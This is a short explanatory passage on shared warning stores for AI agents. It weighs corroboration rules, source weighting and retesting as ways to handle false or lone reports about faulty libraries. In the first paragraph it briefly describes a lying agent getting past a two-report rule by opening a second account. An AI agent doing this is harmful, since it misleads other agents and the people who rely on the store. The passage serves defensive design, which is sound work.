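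Requiring corroboration has the same drawback. If a store shows a warning only after two accounts have reported it, the rule blocks a liar with one account, but it also blocks an honest agent that is the only one to have seen a library corrupt data under heavy load. The liar can open a second account, while the honest agent has to wait for another agent to report the same failure. Where accounts are easy to create, the rule may therefore block more true warnings than false ones.

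People deal with this by trusting some sources more than others. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. It points out that agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". A store could still do some of this by giving less weight to a vendor's warning about a rival than to the same warning from an agent with nothing to gain. Wilson's format for cq also lets one entry link to another that it contradicts, so a lone report can stay visible beside the majority's view.

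Retesting eases the trade-off because agents don't have to decide in advance whether the witness is honest. In the earlier example of four agents choosing a library, the three that haven't seen the corruption could run the fourth agent's test under the load the project expects. If the data is corrupted again, they will have avoided the wrong choice with one test. If it isn't, they should trust the warning less, but they shouldn't yet block the agent that gave it, because the fault may be intermittent.
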